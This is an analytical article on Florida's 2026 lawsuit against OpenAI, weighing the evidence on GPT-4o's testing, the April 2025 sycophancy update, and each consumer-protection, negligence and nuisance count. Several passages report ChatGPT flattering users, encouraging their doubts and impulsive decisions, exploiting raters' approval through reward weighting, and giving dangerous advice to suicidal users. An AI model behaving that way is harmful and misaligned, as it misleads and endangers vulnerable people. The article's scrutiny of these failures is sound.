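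The state's lawyers give no source for either claim. Florida may have taken them from the complaint Adam Raine's parents filed nine months earlier, which made nearly identical allegations. The date makes the first claim plausible, but companies often time announcements to compete with a rival's event without cutting anything short. Internal emails or calendars could settle the matter.

The claim that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week has a better source. The Washington Post reported it in July 2024 in an article the Sun Journal also published. Three anonymous people said members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush a new set of tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. The article mentions employees' complaints about the schedule,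 but not Google's conference or a decision by Altman to overrule anyone.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed to the Post that the testing took one week. Florida quotes him calling the schedule "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it", but leaves out his statement that a week was enough to complete the tests.

It also leaves out the preparations he described. In April, he and senior managers, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the final model arrived. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised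 more time in future.

Florida's lawyers cite Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*, a summary of the Post's article, rather than the article itself. They contrast the one week with "the months of testing required", but other testing did last months. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company's public account of the model's safety, more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions from early March to late June. They did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and looked for problems including self-harm, violence and a tendency to treat the model as a person.

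That is a substantial answer to the state, but it has two weaknesses. First, much of the testing concerned the new voice feature, and some of it took place after the public could already use GPT-4o for text. Second, OpenAI had allowed more time for GPT-4, its previous major model. It began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), about seven months before its release. GPT-4o launched about ten weeks after outside testing began.

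The content of the hurried tests is a bigger problem for Florida's case than their length. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, they covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk for the other three. None of them tested how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager or a man losing touch with reality, so another month of them would probably not have revealed those dangers.

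The state could make more use of a warning that OpenAI published in August 2024, eight months before Adam Raine died. During early testing, the company had noticed people using language that suggested they were forming a connection with GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact*. The warning shows that OpenAI knew of the risk of emotional dependence, whatever the reason for the launch date.

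### The people who left

In a footnote, the state's lawyers assert that the rushed review "led to" the departures of Sutskever and Leike. They cite nothing to support this, and the claim doesn't explain either departure well. Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike said he left because the company had given his team too few resources and too little say. Sutskever had been absent since November 2023, when he voted to fire Altman, who then returned. OpenAI announced Sutskever's resignation the day after the launch.

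The state also cites William Saunders, a former member of the superalignment team, who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch of GPT-4o, so he can help show that the company habitually rushed, but not what happened that May.

The state also quotes a June 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories wanted companies to let their workers speak publicly about risks. Their demand was a reasonable response to OpenAI's exit agreements, which at the time allowed the company to cancel the shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The agreements help explain why so many of the accounts are anonymous,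 but those accounts are still hard to check.

### How approval produces flattery

The clearest evidence that OpenAI put users' approval ahead of caution concerns how the company trains its models, and dates from April 2025, almost a year after the launch.

A model learns to favor answers that receive high scores. Each score combines several ratings, called reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal strongly affects which answers the model learns to favor, as a hypothetical example shows.

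| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| User approval, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Score if quality counts for 80 percent | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Score if quality counts for 40 percent | 6.8 | 7.4 |

With the second set of weights, training would push the model toward flattery even though nobody had asked for it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model exploiting the quirks of the people who judge it instead of improving its answers.

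### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over April 24 and 25, 2025. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

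OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had passed the company's checks. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. Employees had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but OpenAI had no test for it before release. Managers put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts, which OpenAI called "the wrong call".

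By Sunday, April 27, the problem was obvious. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for stopping a release, even if users liked the new version. It also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus".

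### Two versions of GPT-4o in one paragraph

Florida's complaint conflates this update with GPT-4o as a whole. The state's lawyers write that Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking, Jesse Van Rootselaar, Sam Nelson and Allan Brooks all used GPT-4o, and that OpenAI has admitted the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI made that admission in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which announced that it was withdrawing the update. The preceding sentence, which the software developer Simon Willison also quoted in his own *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, limits the criticism to "this update".

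The dates also rule out the faulty update as the main explanation for what happened to any of these people. Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update. Brooks's long conversation about mathematics took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Nelson died at the end of that month and Enneking in August. Some of them may have used the faulty version, but only for a few days.

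The complaint makes a smaller error in saying that GPT-4o introduced ChatGPT's memory feature. OpenAI began testing the feature in February 2024, three months before it launched the model. The company did say that memory can sometimes worsen the effects of sycophancy, though it had no evidence that memory generally increases sycophancy.

Florida would have a stronger argument if it distinguished between the two versions. The flattery that Steven Adler measured in Brooks's conversation came from the version OpenAI had restored as "more balanced". The rollback therefore removed an extreme case of sycophancy but left a good deal of sycophancy in place. By then OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the danger to users' mental health, so it could hardly claim that it hadn't known.

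OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after protests from users, some of whom had grown attached to its manner. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, almost four months before Florida sued, so an order to withdraw it would now have no effect.

### From haste to harm

To connect the hurried launch to a death, Florida would need to prove that OpenAI would have found the danger if it had taken more time, that it would have fixed it, and that the fix would have prevented the death. The evidence about May 2024 doesn't prove the first point, because the hurried tests concerned other dangers. OpenAI also released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the following year, so the model that Adam Raine used in 2025 was probably quite different from the one OpenAI had tested in a week.

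Those updates could also hurt OpenAI because the company could have tested each one for sycophancy but didn't do so until after the April failure. That gap lasted a year, so a deadline set by Google's conference can't explain it. Neglect of a known problem is a better explanation, and it would support the state's negligence claims without proof that anyone was racing a competitor.

The commercial motive is also less certain for the April update than the state suggests. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy as a "feature" to keep people talking and sell subscriptions. But OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days. A business that rewards a model for pleasing customers can make it sycophantic without intending to. To prove that motive, the state would need internal documents showing that managers knew flattery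 increased use and kept it for that reason.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI argues that it learns to make AI safe partly by releasing it. At a TED conference in April 2025, Altman described putting systems into the world "while the stakes are relatively low" and learning from the results. Florida presents this as a choice to release products "rather than using safety guardrails", but Altman didn't reject guardrails in the words Florida quotes. The lawyers point out that he spoke on the day Adam Raine died.

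The argument has some force. Testers can't easily reproduce months of conversation with a lonely or delusional person, and a company that waited until it had found every fault would never release anything. OpenAI wrote after the April rollback that real use helps it notice subtle changes that its tests miss. It recognized the fault that led to the rollback within about two days.

But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users, and their reaction misled the company. People who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it as a defect. Gradual release works best when the harm is visible and the company is measuring it, but in April 2025 OpenAI was measuring approval. Gradual release is also harder to defend when employees have been discussing the danger for some time than when nobody foresaw it. And the users who are harmed while the company learns haven't agreed to take part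 in an experiment.

When Florida sued, OpenAI did not address the accusation of haste in its statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). Two months later, the company delayed the release of its Astra model to strengthen security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The delay shows that OpenAI is willing to postpone a major product, though it came after a series of publicized security incidents in the industry and while Florida's suit was pending.

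## The four consumer-protection counts

Florida brings ten claims over this conduct, the first four under FDUTPA. The act bans unfair, deceptive and unconscionable practices in trade or commerce. Trade or commerce includes services offered without a sale and the activities of nonprofits, according to the text published by the Florida Senate. OpenAI therefore can't easily avoid the act by arguing that many people use ChatGPT for free or that a foundation governs the company.

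The legislature told courts to give "great weight" to how the federal consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the federal courts had interpreted a similar federal ban as of July 1, 2017. A judge in Highlands County can therefore draw on decades of guidance about advertising, although all of it is older than ChatGPT. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the privacy group EPIC welcomed the suit and argued that "No law has an AI exemption." That is a good answer to the view that a chatbot needs its own statute, but the state still has to show that the facts meet each test.

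### Count I: unfair practices

Florida's lawyers plead two versions of the unfairness test. Under the older one, which the Florida Supreme Court used in 2003, a practice is unfair if it runs against settled public policy and is also immoral, oppressive, unscrupulous or seriously harmful to consumers. A Florida appeals court used the newer one in a 2014 case against Porsche. It has three parts:

- The practice causes consumers substantial injury.
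- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

The newer test is closer to the FTC's own, and it leaves less room for a judge's moral views.

The Florida Attorney General's Office lists ten unfair practices, including failing to warn of dangers, making ChatGPT available to children without a parent's consent, testing it too little, and giving it features that encourage compulsive use. Two of the ten are almost the same, since one is the lack of "adequate" age verification and the other is the lack of "any".

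The deaths best fit the first part of the newer test, which requires substantial injury. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC counted unwarranted risks to health and safety as substantial injury, but said that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough. Advice to combine kratom with Xanax clearly poses a health risk, but loneliness and attachment to a chatbot are harder to count as substantial injury.

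On the second part, the state's lawyers assert that the harms outweigh "any benefits" of ChatGPT, but they don't describe or measure those benefits. That comparison is difficult to win because ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. They would do better to compare ChatGPT with a safer version of itself. Users would lose very little if ChatGPT never told a suicidal teenager how to hide an injury, so even a modest reduction in risk could outweigh that loss.

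The third part of the test depends on who was hurt. An adult who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes can check its answers, but a delusional person may be unable to recognize that anything needs checking, and a child may not know how. Florida adds that "innocent bystanders" can't avoid the harm either. That is true of the people shot at Florida State University, but the test concerns injury to consumers, and they weren't hurt as customers of OpenAI. The shooting therefore fits Count I less well than the suicides do.

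### Count II: unconscionable practices

A contract is unconscionable if it is so one-sided that a court should not enforce it. Florida courts require both procedural unconscionability, meaning the weaker party had no meaningful choice, and substantive unconscionability, meaning the terms unreasonably favor the other party.

For the first, the state points out that OpenAI offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, that they don't give people a reasonable chance to understand how ChatGPT works, and that children can't realistically negotiate. The point about children is somewhat persuasive. The rest applies to nearly every online service, and an adult who dislikes OpenAI's terms can use a different chatbot.

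The second is a bigger problem. Florida's lawyers say the terms are one-sided because OpenAI misleads people about safety and hasn't built adequate safety features, but neither is a contract term. They don't quote a single clause, though they could have quoted the one in OpenAI's terms of use that has limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid over the previous year.

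Count II is also in tension with the state's claim about children's data, in which the state alleges that people can start chatting without an account, before they have seen or agreed to any terms. If those users have no contract with OpenAI, Count II's claim of an unfair contract can't apply to them.

The state's best reply is that FDUTPA bans unconscionable "acts or practices", not just unconscionable contracts, and the state's lawyers do say that OpenAI's conduct shocks the conscience. But if a judge accepted that broader meaning, the question would be much the same as in Count I, because the lawyers list the same ten practices almost word for word under both counts. This count is probably the weakest of the four.

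### Count III: deceptive practices

For Count III, the state must show that OpenAI was likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, adequately tested, capable of complex tasks and having human characteristics, and that the company failed to warn of the chatbot's dangers.

Courts distinguish factual claims from puffery, which is sales talk so vague or exaggerated that reasonable buyers don't rely on it. The state's examples include both.

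| Statement | Source | Could a court check it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | OpenAI's LinkedIn page | Partly, by finding out which protections teenagers get automatically |
| Its teen protections are "always-on" | LinkedIn advertisement | Yes, by testing teenagers' accounts |
| It was "built with safety in mind" | ChatGPT's website | Hardly, because almost any safety work would make it true |
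| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI's website | Hardly, because it describes an aim |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman | Mostly sales talk |
| ChatGPT agent beats people at data-science tasks "by a significant margin" | OpenAI's blog, July 2025 | Yes, by repeating the tests |
| ChatGPT can help run a 2,000-acre farm | 2026 advertising campaign | Partly, by trying the tasks shown |

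Mealey's reported in *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) that the state's filing opens with a screenshot containing the words "built with safety in mind." Florida gave that phrase the most prominent place, but the LinkedIn statements are more useful to the state. According to PPC Land (2026), the advertisement told parents that "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT.

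OpenAI can defend the phrase "by default". When the state's lawyers looked at the LinkedIn page on June 1, 2026, the company had been using age prediction for months, so many teenagers got stricter settings without a parent doing anything. "Helps" is also a cautious word because it doesn't promise to prevent every harm. "Always-on" is riskier because the protections are not on for a 15-year-old whom the software mistakes for an adult, and a parent could reasonably read the advertisement as a promise about every teenager. To prove the claim false, the state would need to know how often the software makes that mistake, and OpenAI has the data.

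Altman's line about Ph.D.s is easier to defend, because few people would think they were literally getting a team of scholars. But a customer might take it to mean that ChatGPT's answers are about as dependable as an expert's, particularly if OpenAI also promotes ChatGPT for health care on social media, as the state says it does.

### The evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable

The state's broadest figure comes from an international study, led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, of how AI chatbots answer questions about the news. Florida's lawyers say around 45 percent of answers contained errors and misrepresented the news. The study found significant problems in 45 percent of answers, but these included poor sourcing. About 20 percent of answers had major accuracy problems. The figures also combine four chatbots, and Google's Gemini did much worse than ChatGPT.

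The lawyers also cite a Washington Post review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. They quote some appalling answers, including one that described school shootings as "a perfect tool for the deep state". The Post found that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". But users had shared these conversations publicly, so they may be odder than most. The quotations show that ChatGPT can produce such answers, but they don't show how often it does. The ratio is hard to interpret by itself, because "yes" is the right answer to many requests.

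Lawyers' mistakes are more persuasive evidence, because lawyers have professional reasons to be careful. If they trust ChatGPT too much, ordinary consumers may too. ChatGPT has invented court cases that lawyers then cited to judges. A California lawyer was fined $10,000, one in New York $5,000 and one in Florida $1,000. Mark Klingensmith, then chief judge of a Florida appeals court, raised the problem in 2024 and has since said that the number of filings with AI misuse "has increased over time". However, the state doesn't say that any of these lawyers relied on an advertisement.

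For health care, Florida relies on a randomized study by Andrew Bean and colleagues. Its lawyers say that people who used AI were "misdiagnosed by the AI" as often as people who tried to diagnose themselves. The study did find that members of the public were no better at identifying a condition with a chatbot than without one. But the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when the researchers gave them the same cases directly. Much of the trouble came from the conversation, in which people left out important details or didn't pick the right suggestion from several.

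That distinction doesn't help OpenAI, because the company sells the public conversations with a chatbot. In one example, two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. If OpenAI's advertising leads people to expect dependable medical guidance, the inconsistent advice matters more than the model's score when tested alone.

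The state still has to match each error to a claim about what ChatGPT can do. ChatGPT told one user "You do NOT need a CPA" (an accountant), but bad tax advice doesn't show that it can't keep a farm's planting records. Florida would have a stronger case if it showed what the health posts promised and tested the current model on the same tasks.

### What OpenAI's warnings do to the claim

Florida's lawyers object that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. ChatGPT has long displayed a notice near the text box saying that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. OpenAI's terms of use contain a similar warning. The state's passage on marketing doesn't address either one.

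These warnings seriously weaken the claim that OpenAI hid ChatGPT's unreliability, but they don't settle the question, because the FTC has long held that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. A judge would have to consider how prominent the warnings were and whether people saw them before they paid.

The warnings help OpenAI much less on safety, because a warning protects a company only against the danger it describes. Someone told that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" would expect it to get a date or a sum wrong, but not to discourage a suicidal boy from letting his family find out.

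OpenAI did disclose one such danger in its 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which said the model might give advice on committing crimes. The state cites this to show that the company knew. The state's lawyers join the opening of one sentence to a later one and leave out OpenAI's explanation that it uses human feedback to improve the model's behavior. But in the full passage, OpenAI still admits that the problem remained. OpenAI could answer that it hid nothing, but a technical report is a poor way to warn a 15-year-old or a parent.

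Two of the other alleged deceptions have weaker support. The state says OpenAI falsely claimed to test ChatGPT adequately, but the complaint's passage on marketing doesn't quote any statement about testing. The state also treats ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language as a false claim to be human, citing an experiment in which people picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. But the participants had to guess which was which, while people who open ChatGPT know they are using a chatbot. The state has a stronger fallback argument, which is that some users know ChatGPT is a machine but wrongly believe it is aware and cares about them.

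OpenAI responded to the suit by repeating that safety is a core part of its development, RTTNews reported in *Florida Takes Legal Action Against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Florida calls a nearly identical statement deceptive.

### Count IV: data from children under 13

FDUTPA lets the state treat a breach of certain other laws as a breach of FDUTPA. For Count IV, Florida uses COPPA, under which a company covered by the law must do five things:

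- give notice of what it collects from children and how it uses it;
- get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing it;
- let parents review the information and refuse further use;
- not make a child disclose more than an activity reasonably requires;
- protect the information.

The state alleges that OpenAI collects data from children through ChatGPT, including their ages, locations, recordings and health information, without giving proper notice or getting parents' consent. OpenAI also refuses to show parents their child's conversations. That may be reasonable when the child is 16, but COPPA gives the parents of a nine-year-old a right to see them.

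FDUTPA incorporates other laws as they stood on July 1, 2017. That shouldn't hurt the state much, because all five duties are older, but Florida would have trouble using the stricter requirements that the FTC added to its COPPA rule in 2025.

The harder issue is whether COPPA covers ChatGPT. The law applies to services directed to children, and to other services whose operator has "actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child". Florida relies on the actual-knowledge test. Its lawyers say elsewhere that OpenAI aimed several functions at minors, but in Count IV they don't allege that ChatGPT as a whole is directed to children.

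They cite three kinds of evidence of actual knowledge: widespread news reports that young children use chatbots, a survey in which 9 percent of 8- and 9-year-olds and 20 percent of preteens did so, and children's ability to get an account by entering a false date of birth.

This evidence shows that OpenAI must know some children under 13 use ChatGPT, but not that it knew it was collecting data from any particular child. When the FTC wrote its COPPA rule in 1999, its example of such knowledge was a company learning a child's age or grade from a registration form or a worried parent. The false birth dates may even help OpenAI, because a child who claims to be 18 has hidden the age that would trigger the law.

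OpenAI's own records could help show that it knew a child's age. A child might tell ChatGPT, "I'm in third grade." If ChatGPT's memory feature stored that detail and used it in later answers, OpenAI would have trouble denying that it had the information. It could still argue that it doesn't know what a stored message says until an employee reads it. Age prediction raises a similar issue, though its cutoff is 18.

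Florida gives no source for its estimate that "tens of thousands" of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. The number is plausible, because the state has roughly 450,000 children aged 8 and 9, and the survey's 9 percent would be about 40,000 of them. But the survey covered chatbots in general, so some of those children may never have used ChatGPT.

Count IV was also OpenAI's reason for moving the case to federal court, where it remained for the summer, but Florida argued that many of the alleged practices had nothing to do with COPPA, WQCS reported.

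### The exclusion for injury and death

Deaths are the most striking part of Florida's case, but FDUTPA does not apply to "a claim for personal injury or death", according to the Florida Senate's *2026 Florida Statutes* (2026), so a family can't use it to recover damages for a death.

Other statutes suggest that the exclusion also limits suits by the attorney general, though Florida could argue that it limits only private suits. When the legislature passed HB 3, its law on minors' social media accounts, it specified that FDUTPA's exclusions would not apply to the attorney general's suits under that law. It did the same for a law on age checks for pornography. It would have had no reason to do so if the exclusions never applied to him.

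The exclusion still leaves Florida several remedies. A request for a penalty or an injunction is not naturally "a claim for personal injury or death", even when the state uses a death as evidence that a practice was dangerous. Florida can also seek money for consumers' financial losses, such as the price of a subscription bought because of a false advertisement. But OpenAI will probably argue that Counts I and II are in substance injury claims, and the more the state's lawyers talk about deaths, the easier that argument becomes. Counts III and IV are safer because Count III concerns misleading advertising, which is a wrong in itself, and Count IV concerns data.

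The financial losses may be small. Someone who paid $20 a month for a year could get back at most $240, and someone who used ChatGPT for free paid nothing. Florida says free users gave OpenAI their data in exchange for the service, but a court would have to decide what one person's data were worth. To win large sums, the state needs penalties under FDUTPA or damages under its other six counts.

FDUTPA also exempts publishers that pass on information for others without knowing that it violates the act. That exemption is unlikely to cover OpenAI's own advertisements, and ChatGPT composes its answers rather than reprinting someone else's.

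### What the penalties could come to

The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) sets a maximum penalty of $10,000 for each willful violation, including violations the company should have known about. That standard is easier to meet than actual knowledge, but under COPPA the state must prove that OpenAI had actual knowledge of a child's age before willfulness matters.

The penalty section doesn't define what counts as one violation, and the total depends almost entirely on that definition. The table illustrates this by taking "tens of thousands" of children to mean 20,000 and assuming that each had 50 conversations. It doesn't estimate what OpenAI will pay.

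| One violation is | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One advertisement | 10 (assumed) | $100,000 |
| One user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| One conversation with such a user | 1 million | $10 billion |

The first amount would be negligible for OpenAI. The third is 100,000 times as large for the same conduct. Counting children seems most natural for Count IV, because COPPA requires consent from each child's parent. For deception, the state could try to count every Floridian who saw an advertisement, but it hasn't said how many did.

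OpenAI can point out that the part of FDUTPA on how social media platforms treat their users makes each failure to comply a separate violation, while the general penalty section has no such rule. Even if a judge counted 20,000 violations, $10,000 is only the maximum per violation, and the judge could impose $100 for each. The US Constitution also prohibits excessive fines.

Any penalties would go into the state's general fund, not to the families. A court can waive the penalties if the company has already repaid the consumers it harmed, which gives OpenAI a reason to settle.

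Time limits are unlikely to matter, because the state generally has four years from a violation to sue and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about three and a half years before Florida filed.

### The remedies sought in June

In its June filing, the state asked for:

- a judgment that OpenAI and Altman violated FDUTPA, created a public nuisance and breached their duty of care to consumers;
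- a permanent injunction against the practices that violate FDUTPA or the nuisance laws;
- a permanent ban on collecting data from children under 13 unless OpenAI meets the five COPPA requirements;
- a permanent ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them;
- civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation;
- damages, including triple and punitive damages;
- lawyers' fees and the costs of the investigation.

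Within the four FDUTPA counts, the lawyers also asked for restitution, which returns money to customers, and disgorgement, which takes away profits from wrongdoing.

The request for triple damages is puzzling because the remedies section in the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) lets the attorney general recover consumers' "actual damages" and doesn't mention tripling them. The section also limits what the state can recover for honest mistakes made despite reasonable precautions. OpenAI might use that defense for children whom its age software missed, though it would have to show that its precautions were reasonable.

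The ban on collecting children's data could change ChatGPT more than a fine would. To obey it reliably, OpenAI might have to check everyone's age, or stop letting people in Florida chat without an account.

FDUTPA lets a court go well beyond the specific orders on this list. The court can place "reasonable restrictions" on a company's future activities and even order the company to reorganize, but an injunction normally takes effect only within Florida. In September, the state added to its June requests by specifically asking the court to keep all minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

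## Negligence, defective product, fraud and nuisance, and the tobacco precedent

FDUTPA excludes claims for personal injury and death, so Florida needs another legal basis to recover money for the deaths it describes. Counts V to IX, which run from negligence to fraud, are common-law claims, based on rules judges developed in earlier cases. Count X, for public nuisance, relies on both common law and statutes.

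### Whose injuries the state can claim

Injured people usually bring claims like those in Counts V to IX themselves. The Florida Attorney General's Office says it may bring them "as the public interest requires". A federal appeals court recognized such a broad power in 1976, when Florida's attorney general sued a group of oil companies. But that case concerned losses to government bodies, and the power to file a suit doesn't give the state a right to collect for someone else's injury.

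States can sometimes sue on behalf of their residents under a doctrine called *parens patriae*. The US Supreme Court held in 1982 that a state doing so must have an interest of its own, such as the health of its population, beyond the interests of particular people. The doctrine works best for injunctions, because if a state could collect damages for individuals, a company might have to pay twice for the same injury. Joshua Enneking's mother, for instance, is already suing OpenAI over his death. Florida law also gives wrongful-death claims to the representative of the dead person's estate, so the state almost certainly can't collect for Enneking or for the men killed at Florida State University.

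The state could instead claim its own losses, such as the cost of police work and medical care. In the nuisance count, its lawyers allege "severe economic costs" but give no figure. They also face a 1999 ruling by a Miami judge that a county couldn't recover the cost of emergency services from gun makers without the legislature's authorization.

This problem could defeat all five counts because Florida requests only damages in them. An injunction would have to come from the FDUTPA counts or the nuisance count.

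### Negligence and gross negligence

To prove negligence, Florida must show that OpenAI had a duty to take care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused harm. The Florida Supreme Court held in 1992 that people whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others generally have a duty to guard against it.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let Garcia's negligence and product liability claims proceed under Florida law, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026). The ruling helps Florida argue that OpenAI had a duty of care, but Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and a state judge in Highlands County doesn't have to follow it.

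Florida's lawyers also argue, less persuasively, that OpenAI accepted its duties "as a condition for the privilege of selling" ChatGPT in the state. They don't identify any license or agreement that imposed such a condition.

In its negligence claim, the state alleges unsafe design, poor testing and a failure to warn. OpenAI's admission that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy in April 2025 is good evidence of poor testing. The claim is weakest on causation, because Florida must show that better testing would have prevented a harm for which the state itself can recover.

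To find gross negligence, Florida courts look for a clear and present danger, awareness of that danger, and conscious disregard of it. The state's lawyers use much of this language, but they also allege that OpenAI "should have been aware" of the danger, which describes only ordinary negligence. Their main example is the hurried launch of GPT-4o, but the tests for that launch covered cyberattacks and weapons, not conversations with suicidal people. An internal warning about such conversations that managers read and ignored would be stronger evidence.

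Gross negligence could lead to punitive damages. A plaintiff in Florida can't formally claim these until a judge has seen evidence that could justify them, which is why the state's lawyers "reserve the right" to seek them in Counts VI to VIII. But they also request punitive damages in the list of remedies at the end of the complaint, and OpenAI could ask the judge to strike that request.

### Defective design

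Strict liability applies only to products, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is one. If it is, Florida can use either of two tests for a design defect.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another foreseeable way. The Florida Supreme Court endorsed this test in a 2015 asbestos case and declined to make plaintiffs prove that a safer design existed. This helps the state, which could rely on ChatGPT's answers to Adam Raine without first proving that OpenAI could have designed a safer chatbot.

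The state's lawyers describe the defect as ChatGPT "proactively" suggesting self-harm or violence, but in many of the published conversations, including Phoenix Ikner's, the user raised the subject first. The state could avoid this difficulty by arguing that consumers expect a chatbot to handle dangerous subjects safely, whoever raises them.

Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The Florida Attorney General's Office counts among these dangers "the extinction of humanity", which Altman has discussed as a possible result of AI. His warnings mostly concern much more powerful future systems, so they have little bearing on the design of a chatbot that people use now.

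The benefits are easier to demonstrate. OpenAI says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. But a small group could still spend hours on it, and those users are the most likely to be at risk.

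A specific safer design would strengthen the state's case under either test. Florida's lawyers propose three changes:

- leave out the features that cause harm;
- follow scientists' recommendations on safety testing;
- keep the safety research teams that OpenAI dissolved.

The first would change ChatGPT but is vague, and the other two concern how OpenAI runs its business. The lawyers could have proposed turning memory off by default, ending role-play when a user mentions suicide, or having a person review conversations that show repeated warning signs.

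OpenAI has since introduced some safeguards of this kind. Rinkerman noted that in May 2026 it announced Trusted Contact, which lets adults choose a friend or relative whom the company may notify if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. Enneking had died nine months earlier. Florida's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. But if OpenAI denied that the improvement was feasible, the state could use it to show that it was.

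The hardest part of this count is connecting a particular design change to a particular injury in Florida. Trusted Contact, for example, would have helped Enneking only if he had signed up for it.

### Failure to warn

To prove Count VIII, Florida must show that OpenAI knew or should have known of a danger, that its warnings were inadequate, and that better warnings would have prevented harm. The state alleges that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence, or cause addiction or cognitive decline in teenagers.

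The alleged danger of cognitive decline is a poor basis for this claim, because the studies Florida cites don't establish that danger. Emotional dependence is a better basis, because OpenAI knew of that risk by August 2024.

The main difficulty is showing that a warning would have changed what someone did. A person in crisis might ignore it, and the people shot at Florida State had no chance to read one. The argument is most promising for warnings to parents, because a mother who knew that a homework tool might discuss suicide methods with her son could supervise him or keep him off it.

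### Fraudulent misrepresentation

To prove fraud, Florida must show that OpenAI knowingly made a false statement about an important fact, intended people to act on it, and harmed people who did. The state relies on OpenAI's statements that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and that safety is central to the company's mission.

The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" isn't normally enough for fraud. They also say consumers relied on the two statements at issue. Florida's court rules require plaintiffs to plead fraud in detail, and the fraud count doesn't name a Floridian who read either statement.

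The users in the state's main examples also can't have relied on the LinkedIn post, because the number in its web address indicates that OpenAI published it in April 2026, months after the four deaths in those examples. Since Florida can challenge the same words as deceptive under FDUTPA without proving that anyone relied on them, Count IX seems the weakest of the ten.

### Public nuisance

To prove a public nuisance, Florida must show that OpenAI unreasonably interfered with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. This count suits a government plaintiff, unlike the preceding five. A court can order the defendant to stop the harm and pay to repair it.

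The Florida Attorney General's Office defines a nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". Almost any unpopular or risky product might fit that definition. Section 60.05, one of the laws the office cites, lets the attorney general sue over nuisances defined in another section, which mainly concerns buildings and other physical places. A common-law nuisance claim is therefore probably more useful against a chatbot.

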